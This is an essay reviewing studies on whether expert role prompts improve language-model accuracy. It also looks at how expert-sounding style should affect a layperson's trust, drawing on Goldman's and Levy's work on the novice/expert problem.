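A positive role effect, meaning higher accuracy under a role than at baseline, is weak evidence by itself that the role adds competence. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of drug interaction questions correctly at baseline and 84% when prompted as a cardiologist. It might also score 84% as a historian, in which case any expert title, or perhaps any extra sentence, could produce the gain. It might fall back to 80% when the prompt says "heart specialist" instead of "cardiologist", which would mean the gain depended on a single word. Or it might also gain four points on geography, which greater competence in cardiology would not easily explain. There is a good case for crediting the role only if the gain appears in the domain the role names, does not appear with unrelated expert roles, and survives rewording.

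### Adding an ability and eliciting one

Even a gain that passed all these tests might not be a new ability. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes the usual intuition that role prompts elicit knowledge the model already has.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture. They call everything else that affects an answer, including the prompt, background conditions. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability, and a better lamp would help him use it without teaching him anything about vases. On this account, a role prompt can likewise help a model use a competence it already has, but doesn't add one.

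On the simplest definition of this kind, a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this is too generous. Kevin might sort a particular set of vases perfectly because he has seen them before and memorised their labels. A chatbot told by its user to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

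They therefore make the definition conditional. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across relevant questions when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions. One sign of trying is that the answer changes when a relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when an irrelevant part does. For instance, switching to azithromycin should change the advice about simvastatin, but replacing "Can I take" with "Is it safe to take" should not.

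To apply the definition, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards the answers on which it wasn't trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. So if a model scores 80% at baseline and 95% when prompted as a cardiologist, and the answers pass the test for trying, the role improved its performance but didn't give it the ability. The model could do the task all along, and the baseline score understated this.

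This result partly depends on where Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary of the model, a choice they describe as largely conventional. They suggest that anything an evaluator holds fixed across all tests can count as part of the model. A hospital that never runs its chatbot without the cardiologist prompt could reasonably treat the prompt as part of what it is testing, and say that the deployed system has an ability because of the role. They also distinguish a generic ability from one a model has in a particular deployment. If a model gives the right warning only after a prompt no patient would think to type, it has the generic ability, but that ability doesn't help patients.

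The distinction between eliciting competence and adding it is less clear when a prompt contains more than a job title. Some experiments use expert descriptions of a hundred words or more that include advice on how to do the task. If accuracy rises, the advice may be the cause, and a user could give the same advice without mentioning an expert.

### Whether expert roles raise accuracy

In 2023 Xu and colleagues introduced ExpertPrompting, in which a language model first writes a description of the ideal expert for each request and then answers as that expert. In the same year Kong and colleagues presented role-play prompting, in which the role could be unusual, such as the coin in a puzzle about coin flips. Both groups reported gains. A year later Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

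Much of the early research can't show whether an expert role adds competence. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying the version. Some didn't test the model without a persona for comparison, and at least one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, so any gain could have come from the stronger model.

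Basil and colleagues ran a more controlled test on six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second consists of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark with ten options per question. They tested twelve prompts, including eight that assigned an expert role and three that assigned a character with little knowledge. They asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answers vary between runs.

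No expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model on GPQA Diamond, or for five of the six models on MMLU-Pro, where Basil and colleagues counted nine statistically significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved on MMLU-Pro under all five expert roles. It gained 8.9 points as an engineering expert (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, and Basil and colleagues suspect the improvement is a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

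The width of that interval also limits the other results, because with a margin of about six points either way, the experiment would usually have missed an expert role that truly added two points. Repeating each question 25 times doesn't help much, because it reduces the noise in a model's answer to a given question but doesn't increase the number of questions. The experiment provides good evidence against large gains from expert roles but little evidence about small ones.

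Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a better chance of finding small effects. They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some expert roles, such as "an expert in biology", stayed the same throughout a task. For the others, a language model wrote three increasingly narrow roles for each question, such as an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilisation.

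The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. It never did significantly worse under the experts written for each question, and it did better in 37% of tasks under the middle level of specialisation. Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22% of tasks under the narrowest experts and better in half as many. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues pooled all models and tasks in a regression, the two narrower kinds of expert produced significant gains. The broad experts and the fixed ones had positive effects too small to distinguish from zero.

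*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) is the most negative of the three studies. It tests six small open-weight models, most with seven or eight billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. In its main result, accuracy falls from 71.6% at baseline to 68.0% under a role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% under a description of about 150 tokens. The paper doesn't name the model behind these figures, but the baseline is almost identical to the 71.7% it reports elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B.

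Hu and colleagues' detailed results make the loss harder to blame on expertise. Of MMLU's four subject groups, they used matching expert roles for the sciences and humanities, and a "helpful assistant" role for the social sciences and "other". Their full table shows that Qwen2.5-7B scores the same with and without the role in the sciences (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). Its whole loss, from 71.7% to 69.0%, comes from the two groups in which it wasn't playing an expert. This doesn't fit their statement that the expert role lowered accuracy in all four groups, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

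Llama-3.1-8B's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8% under the helpful-assistant role, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The role is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of the subject. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write out its answers, and a long instruction may change those probabilities without changing what the model would say in a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B also lost about 14 points under the matching expert roles in the sciences and humanities. Those roles may well do harm here, but the scoring method is an equally plausible explanation.

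Hu and colleagues did find gains on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten. Long expert roles raised the marks for extracting information by 0.65, for science by 0.60 and for reasoning by 0.40, but lowered those for coding by 0.65. A lower mark can reflect a loss of accuracy. For example, when asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly gave 35/36 at baseline, since only a pair of ones falls short. When given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine such outcomes. The gains are harder to interpret, because each category has only ten tasks and the marks depend on clarity and depth as well as accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format rather than to new facts.

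They then built a system, PRISM, to keep the gains and avoid the losses. A model generates questions for each role, answers them with and without the role, and compares the two answers. When the answer given with the role is better, it becomes training data for a small addition to the model's weights. A switch turns this addition on or off for each new question. With PRISM and no role prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.7% on MMLU, and its average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model, since its parameters have changed. But they also regard success after a little training as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. Since the training data came entirely from the model itself, PRISM's results support the view that the roles elicited an ability the model already had.

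### Whether the gain follows the named domain

If a role brought out the knowledge of a profession, a model told it is a physicist should answer physics questions better than one told it is an economist. Basil and colleagues compared three kinds of expert on each question, such as a physicist, a mathematician and an economist for a physics question. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three kinds significantly beat the baseline, including the one whose field matched the question. The gains that Gemini 2.0 Flash did show look general, because the engineering role improved its score on a set that also contained law and chemistry, and other expert roles helped too.

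Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that matching the expert role more closely to the task helps only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one to a matching one. On most tasks, they found no significant pattern in how the three kinds of expert ranked. A patient asking about simvastatin would notice little difference between answers from a model told to act as a cardiologist and one told to act as a philosopher.

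Specialisation had a larger effect, 0.8 points for each step from a broad expert to a narrow one. This could be the elicitation effect that advocates of role prompts have in mind, but a narrow expert role also contains a hint. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the part of physics the question is about, and another model had generated that role from the question. Sometimes the role amounts to an instruction. In one set of tasks, a passage contradicts what the model has learned, and the model must answer from the passage. One sample role for these tasks is an expert in applying information from texts "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". Expert roles helped, or at least did no harm, on these tasks for all nine models. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, such a role gets the model to try the right task. One could test whether the expert role adds anything beyond the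 hint by giving the hint alone: "This question is about elastic collisions."

Two models in the study by Hu and colleagues had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Almost any role improved these two models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. In science, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 5.80 out of ten at baseline and 6.20 as a science expert, but averaged 6.51 across all twelve roles, which included writers and critics. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra context prompted more reasoning, regardless of the role.

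Medicine provides the best evidence that a professional role can matter. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that medical roles, such as an emergency physician or a nurse, raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical care tasks and lowered it by similar margins in primary care. One possible explanation is that the role makes the model readier to treat a case as urgent. For example, a model with no role might correctly recognise 70 of 100 urgent cases and 85 of 100 minor ones, while the same model in the role of an emergency physician recognises 85 of the urgent cases and 70 of the minor ones. The total is the same. Someone who tested only the urgent cases would see a large gain in medical competence, when the role had only lowered the threshold for calling a case urgent, though an emergency department might still want that change.

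### Names, colours and longer prompts

A cardiologist's competence doesn't change when she mentions her name. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly unaffected by irrelevant details. Their prompts gave a model one of twelve names ("Your name is Alexander") or one of six favourite colours, but no expertise, and they used the worst result from the names and the worst from the colours. Depending on the model, these details significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

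This method overstates the effect a user would usually see. Even if the names did nothing, the worst of twelve results would tend to fall below the baseline by chance, and the drop of almost 30 points is the largest among many combinations of model and task. But the pooled regression, which doesn't select the worst case, also showed significant losses from names and colours. Larger models weren't significantly more robust. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first without a persona and then revise, helped models with at least 70 billion parameters but made smaller ones worse.

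Most differences between expert roles are much smaller than this. If mentioning a favourite colour can lower a model's performance by more than a matching profession raises it, then comparing one cardiologist prompt with one baseline prompt measures the effect of wording as much as the effect of the role. An experimenter would need to try many phrasings of both prompts and see whether the two groups still differ.

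Averages also hide changes on individual questions. Basil and colleagues report that a role can dramatically raise or lower a model's accuracy on a particular question even when the overall effect is close to zero. Suppose that a cardiologist role corrects ten answers in a set of 200 and makes ten others wrong. The average effect is zero, but the role harms a patient who asks one of the second ten questions, and she can't tell that from the average. This pattern suggests a modest practical use for role prompts, since an operator with a narrow and stable set of questions could test several roles and keep the one that does best on fresh examples.

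### Why the studies partly disagree

| Study | Models | Questions | How the researchers obtained answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basil and colleagues | Six commercial models | 498 hard multiple-choice questions | 25 written answers per question and prompt | A general prompt describing a "very intelligent assistant" |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | 21,575 questions, some multiple-choice and some requiring a worked answer | One written answer each, with randomness switched off | No persona |
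| Hu and colleagues | Six open-weight models, mostly 7 or 8 billion parameters | 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 80 open-ended tasks | Probabilities of the answer letters; marks from another model | The model's default instructions, where it has any |

The studies' baselines aren't equivalent. Basil and colleagues used a baseline prompt that already told the model it was very intelligent, which may have produced part of any effect a flattering role has. Hu and colleagues kept each model's default instructions, which for Qwen2.5-7B describe a helpful assistant. Removing the default instructions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 0.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.4. So some models could score higher with an expert role than with no role, but lower than with their usual one.

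A five-token job title, an expert role written for a single question and a 150-token biography are also different treatments. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than any they tested, write the biographies. Their mathematician is told to double-check every calculation and look out for sign errors, yet the longer roles did more harm on MMLU than the short ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. That would explain why the same roles helped with format and tone, but they didn't look inside the models for such a mode. Their results with a "helpful assistant" role also suggest that the problem isn't specific to experts.

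The results agree fairly well once these differences are taken into account. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a gain of about a point for narrow experts, which is too small for Basil and colleagues to have detected. Large losses appear mainly in small models and under one scoring method. None of the studies found a large gain in accuracy that held across models and depended on the right profession. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and likewise found small overall differences and larger changes in how the answers read.

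### Why roles lower accuracy more easily than they raise it

Basil and colleagues also gave their models roles with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler, described as a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse than its baseline in all three roles, while GPT-4o did significantly worse only as the toddler. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson roles also lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the expert roles had helped. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points as the young child. With dozens of comparisons, a few should reach statistical significance by chance, though this gain is large.

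Such losses don't show that the model has less knowledge while it plays a toddler. The best explanation of a wrong answer may be that the model was producing what a toddler would say. If so, it wasn't trying to answer correctly, and Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the answer when assessing the model's ability in physics. It is harder to tell from the model's answers whether the network still worked out the correct option, and Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal states.

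Models often play ignorance badly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned roles at six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate school, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per level, or 3.5 points over the five steps. Real people at the two extremes would differ far more on a calculus test. The model evidently still uses most of its knowledge when playing someone who wouldn't have it.

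Roles can also lead a model to refuse. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from the wrong domain, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If a role makes it refuse 42% of the questions at random without changing its accuracy on the rest, and refusals are marked as errors, its score falls to about 35%, a role effect of minus 25 points. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the role has masked an ability that the model still has, but the deployed system has lost that ability. If a company permanently sets such a model up as an economist, the model may refuse physics questions that it could have answered.

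Expert roles produced no comparable improvement. An expert role can't supply missing facts, and the default Assistant already resembles a helpful professional, so the prompt "You are an expert" mostly describes what the model already does. A toddler role calls for the opposite behavior, an unrelated profession can lead the model to refuse, and a long biography may interfere with the answer. Roles can lower performance in these ways without requiring any knowledge the model lacks.

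### What models can do without a role

The room for improvement has also shrunk. In the figures that Basil and colleagues cite, people with doctorates in the relevant field answer 65% of GPQA Diamond correctly, and skilled people from other fields reach 34% even with unrestricted use of the web. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 96%. If that figure is right, the model misses about eight of the 198 questions, so an expert role could raise its score by at most 4 points but could lower it by much more.

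Any competence that a score of 96% represents belongs to the underlying model. A user who adds "You are a world-class physicist" and gets an excellent answer would probably have gotten an equally accurate one without it. This is partly an extrapolation, because the models in the three main studies date from 2025 or earlier. Searches found no role experiment on a frontier model released in 2026, though one may exist. Newer models might be better at ignoring irrelevant details, or they might play an ignorant character more faithfully and so lose more accuracy.

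A high score on multiple-choice questions is also weaker evidence of competence than it seems. The correct answer is among the options, so a model can find it by elimination, and the format rarely rewards saying that the question lacks essential information. Some questions may also have been in the training data. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also report that BERT, an older language model, did well on a test of logical inference by relying on shortcuts, such as classifying a conclusion as valid if it shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples designed so that these shortcuts would fail.

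The difference between what a benchmark tests and what its users care about has been called an operationalisation gap. For the patient with two prescriptions, the gap is wide. She doesn't give the model four answers to choose from, she may not mention the drug that matters most, and she may need the model to ask about her kidneys before it says anything else. A model that beats people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond has shown that it knows more than enough chemistry to follow her case, but not that it would handle the conversation as well as her pharmacist. An expert role might make more difference in that conversation than on questions that include all the facts, for example by leading the model to take a history. To find out, researchers would have to test the model on the same patients with the role, without it, and with a plain instruction to ask about other medicines and kidney disease.

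## Expert style and what a layperson can infer from it

A patient who asks whether she can take simvastatin with clarithromycin can't check the pharmacology in the answer, but she can notice how it sounds. Suppose the model, prompted as a cardiologist, writes: "In my practice I hold simvastatin during a macrolide course, since CYP3A4 inhibition raises the risk of rhabdomyolysis. Absent other concerns, resume once the course is complete." The terminology sounds medical ("macrolide" is the family of antibiotics that includes clarithromycin, and "rhabdomyolysis" is the breakdown of muscle). So does the structure, with the recommendation first, then the reason and the follow-up, roughly as in a doctor's letter. "Absent other concerns" is the kind of hedge doctors attach to advice out of habit, so it reveals little about how sure the writer is of this answer. "In my practice" is a claim of training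 and experience.

A writer can change all of this and leave the advice much the same. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) includes pairs of correct answers, one in expert wording and one in lay wording. In one pair, the expert version defines the criminal law term *mens rea* as the "requisite mental state or criminal intent" for liability. The lay version calls it a fancy way of saying that the person meant to do the crime or knew it was wrong. A criminal lawyer might not accept the lay version as correct, because recklessness is enough for some crimes and only the expert version allows for it. Everyday paraphrases sometimes lose part of a technical term's meaning, so style and substance are hard to separate completely. Even so, producing the vocabulary is much easier than acquiring interactional expertise like Collins's.

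### What 38 expert roles changed in the answers

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* measured how role prompts alter open-ended answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions under four conditions. In one, the model received only a neutral instruction, and in another it received a one-line role such as "You are an expert economist". In the other two, it received one of 38 reusable role descriptions from medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. In one of these conditions, a program picked the description whose text was most similar to the question. In the other, the program made a shortlist by similarity and another model, Gemini Flash, chose from it.

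Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each answer from one to five on six qualities, with no indication of which prompt had produced it. The table omits relevance and the correctness of time-sensitive information, which both changed little.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Safety | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| One-line expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
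| Role description picked by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role description chosen from a shortlist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Role descriptions made the answers seem more expert but harder to read, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the overall mark. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. The answers were also much longer, and often had more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations.

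The researchers wrote the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing, so part of the result is that the model followed instructions. The one-line role is a better test of what a job title does by itself. It produced about two thirds of the largest gain in depth and about half of the loss in clarity that came with that gain.

The best prompt depended on what the user wanted. On 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the roles chosen from a shortlist beat the baseline by 0.03 points. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the baseline beat the chosen roles by 0.12 points. The chosen roles led by about 0.06 points in medicine and psychology, while the baseline did best in finance, law, science and technology.

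The simvastatin patient wants medical advice, and roles did best on questions of that kind. But the higher safety marks don't show whether the role helped her. They could reflect a warning she needs, such as what to do about muscle pain, or standard caveats that only give her more to read.

The results also depend on the judgement of a single language model. The experiment had no answer key or human readers, and the paper acknowledges that a judge model may favour length, structure or professional terminology. The mark for depth is the most vulnerable, since a deep answer can be hard to tell from one that only sounds deep. The accuracy result is a little more secure, because a judge swayed by style should have marked the role-prompted answers as more accurate, and it didn't.

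### What an expert manner is evidence of

An expert manner is some evidence of expertise in people because it is hard to fake. Few people who haven't studied pharmacology can talk about enzyme inhibition for ten minutes without making a mistake. Even so, Goldman considers polish in a debate a weak sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have it without the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is among expert witnesses. With a role prompt, a user can get an expert's demeanour from a language model with almost no effort.

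Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference precise. Let C mean that a source is competent on drug interactions, and M that it has an expert manner. Then:

P(C | M) = P(M | C) P(C) / [P(M | C) P(C) + P(M | not C) P(not C)]

Suppose the patient talks to a stranger about her medicines and initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he is competent. Suppose also that 90% of competent people would talk like experts, and 5% of other people would. If the stranger talks like an expert, her estimate should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89.

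Now suppose the source is a language model with the prompt "You are a board-certified cardiologist". The prompt produces the expert manner whether or not the model has accurate information about drug interactions. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and her probability stays at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3. How far the manner should change her estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 18 for the stranger and 1 for the model.

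A weak model may fail to sound like an expert even when prompted to, and a patient can learn more from that failure than from a convincing performance. If a role prompt produces a convincing manner in 98% of competent models and 90% of incompetent ones, a convincing performance raises the probability that the model is competent only from 0.3 to 0.32. An unconvincing one, in which the "cardiologist" mistakes simvastatin for an antibiotic, lowers it to 0.08, provided that the patient notices the mistake.

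Because models can easily imitate the expert manner, it is also less informative when it comes from a person. Suppose that an adviser on a website is equally likely to be a person or a role-prompted model, that the patient can't tell which, and that each has a 0.3 chance of being competent. The expert manner then raises the probability that the adviser is competent to about 0.44, compared with 0.89 if the patient knew the adviser was a person. A pharmacist who answers questions online is therefore harder to recognise as competent than before, even if she hasn't changed.

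A persona can be good evidence of competence if someone assigns it for a reason connected with competence. Suppose a group of hospitals tests chatbots on drug interactions before giving any of them a cardiologist persona, and that 80% of the competent ones and 10% of the others receive it. Seeing the persona on a hospital's website then raises the probability that the chatbot is competent from 0.3 to about 0.77. This evidence comes from the testing, so a patient who types the same prompt into a chatbot at home doesn't gain it, and neither does a patient at the hospital if the staff have since replaced the model and kept the prompt.

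### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she has no opinion she trusts in their field. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that laypeople can't use these well enough to settle a persistent dispute, even among human experts. Role prompts add a further difficulty, because they can lead a model to imitate some of this evidence.

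An expert's argument can give a layperson reason to believe the expert in two ways. She may see that its premises are true and support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks this is difficult because many premises are esoteric, meaning that people outside the field can't tell whether they are true. She may also compare how two experts perform in a debate. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman considers this "dialectical superiority" a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. Levy replies that well-prepared debaters will outperform genuine experts who debate poorly.

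A language model can nearly always produce a rebuttal. If the patient objects that her neighbour took both drugs without harm, the cardiologist persona will answer at once, and it might answer just as readily if an operator had instructed it to defend the combination. A person who has a reply ready has probably met the objection before, but a model can produce good and bad replies equally fast, so the patient has to look for something she can check, which Goldman calls exoteric. If the persona mentions that the leaflet in the simvastatin box warns against taking it with clarithromycin, she can read the leaflet. She would then have a good reason to believe the warning, and it would be just as good if a layperson persona had told her where to look.

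Asking several experts seems a natural safeguard. The patient could prompt the same model as a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a kidney specialist, and find that all three call the combination safe. To see how little this may add, suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim H. In Goldman's Bayesian analysis, once we know X's opinion, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

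If Y blindly follows X, as a disciple follows a guru, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. Y's agreement also adds nothing if he follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he is no less likely to follow X when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For Y's agreement to count, he must have some chance of noticing X's mistakes, either because he has his own evidence or because he examines X's reasons critically.

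Suppose the cardiologist persona's opinion raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.9. If an equally reliable, independent pharmacist agreed, the probability would rise to about 0.99. But the pharmacist persona draws on the same weights as the cardiologist persona. If it therefore agrees with 98% of the cardiologist persona's correct opinions and 90% of its incorrect ones, its agreement raises the probability only to about 0.91.

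These figures are invented, but if a model has absorbed a false claim in training, giving it a new job title will often leave the claim in place. Agreement among personas protects better against answers the model makes up on the spot, but regenerating the answer under a single role would reveal those too. A persona told to look for mistakes might add more than one that gives a second opinion, if it catches any. A different model would help to the extent that it gets different questions wrong.

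Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A disciple who chose his guru carefully might seem to support Coady. He copies the guru's opinion on each question, but his choice of this guru is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Goldman could reply that a careful disciple is more likely to be following a guru who is right, and so isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Neither answer helps the patient with her three personas. The pharmacist persona shares the cardiologist's weights because she typed another prompt into the same chatbot, not because it compared several cardiologists and chose the best.

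Coady also offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, but finds an important truth behind Goldman's principle in economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people copy others' choices despite their own evidence, so a large crowd may reflect the judgement of the first few people. Levy adds that some dependence on others is healthy. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and it takes expertise in a field to know how much trust is too much.

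Credentials are evidence of expertise because of how people get them. On Goldman's account, a degree or licence reflects established experts' judgement that someone has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. A prompt that calls a model "board-certified" gives it the title without the examination. The persona may also claim a medical school and a graduation year, just as the debugger persona in Lu and colleagues' experiments claimed a decade of experience. A patient can look up a human doctor in a public register, but if she looked up the persona's invented name, she might find nobody, or a real doctor with no connection to the chatbot.

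California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, extends the state's rules against falsely implying a health-care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers both what a system tells users and how a company advertises it. A company whose chatbot introduced itself to patients as a board-certified cardiologist would risk breaking the law, even if the chatbot gave good advice.

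Interests and biases are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that wrote a persona's prompt may sell medicines or insurance, and it could instruct the model to call itself "an independent cardiologist" while favouring the company's products. A patient might still think the persona impartial because it has no salary or shares. The patient should ask who runs the system and how they make money.

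Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field the more serious problem, and it is harder for a layperson to detect. If published reports lean towards favourable conclusions, a model trained on them may do the same under every persona.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. He argues that she can sometimes check them even if she can't answer the field's questions herself, because an answer that is esoteric now, meaning that laypeople can't judge it, may become exoteric later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably has a special way of knowing the answers, particularly when there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses to be likely.

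A role prompt can make a model claim a track record, such as "I have managed this interaction many times", without giving it one. Any track record belongs to the underlying model or the deployed system. The patient can't easily compile one from her own experience. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. You can tell that the new pads work, but not whether you needed them. If the patient pauses her simvastatin and stays well, she can't tell whether the warning protected her, because many people who take both drugs come to no harm. To find out, she would have to compare large groups of patients who did and didn't follow the advice.

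Even perfect records can mislead a community that relies on them too heavily. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who repeatedly toss a coin to estimate how often it lands heads. Each scientist's predictions receive a public score. In one version, the scientists use the scores to rank each other but form their estimates only from their own tosses. In the other, they also move their estimates towards those of the top scorers. The second community was less accurate overall, and a scientist's standing in it was a worse guide to the accuracy of her beliefs. Huang attributes this to the scientists agreeing too early with a small group.

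The simulation doesn't show that a patient is wrong to consult a reliable record, since she has no influence on the experts. But if the doctors who evaluate chatbots also consulted the top-ranked one and adjusted their opinions to match its answers, their approval would be weaker evidence, because some of it would reflect the chatbot's influence.

### Whether laypeople can apply these tests

Levy's objections lead to a general argument. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgements outside their own field, and such judgements are unreliable. A layperson who decides which consensus is suitably independent, or which side's funding is more corrupting, does much the same thing with less training, so her verdict should carry little weight.

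Levy thinks that laypeople already use criteria like Goldman's and can gain knowledge by doing so, but that the criteria only extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts medical schools will trust people with medical degrees, while someone who trusts a group of cranks can check credentials just as conscientiously and will end up trusting the people the cranks endorse.

This is most convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, in which industries have paid for skilled imitations of expertise. A role prompt makes such imitation much cheaper. But many of the questions people ask a chatbot, including the patient's, aren't in dispute among experts. She can ask her pharmacist whether the chatbot is right, which extends trust in the way Levy describes.

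Levy also suggests that where a track record is easy to interpret, people will usually have already used it to settle the dispute. This is plausible for old disputes among humans but less so for language models, because developers replace them so often that the available record may be for last year's version.

Levy thinks it would be more useful to change the environment so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability than to teach laypeople better criteria. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped buyers and sellers who no longer knew each other. Requiring chatbots to pass a medical test before they appear as doctors would serve a similar purpose. The persona would then be more common among competent systems than among incompetent ones, so patients would have a reason to take it seriously.

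### How expert style affects readers and models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge a model's answers from their wording. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

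The participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which the participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

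A second set of experiments varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. By the same measure as before, they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word ones.

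People gave lower estimates of a model's accuracy when it wrote "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

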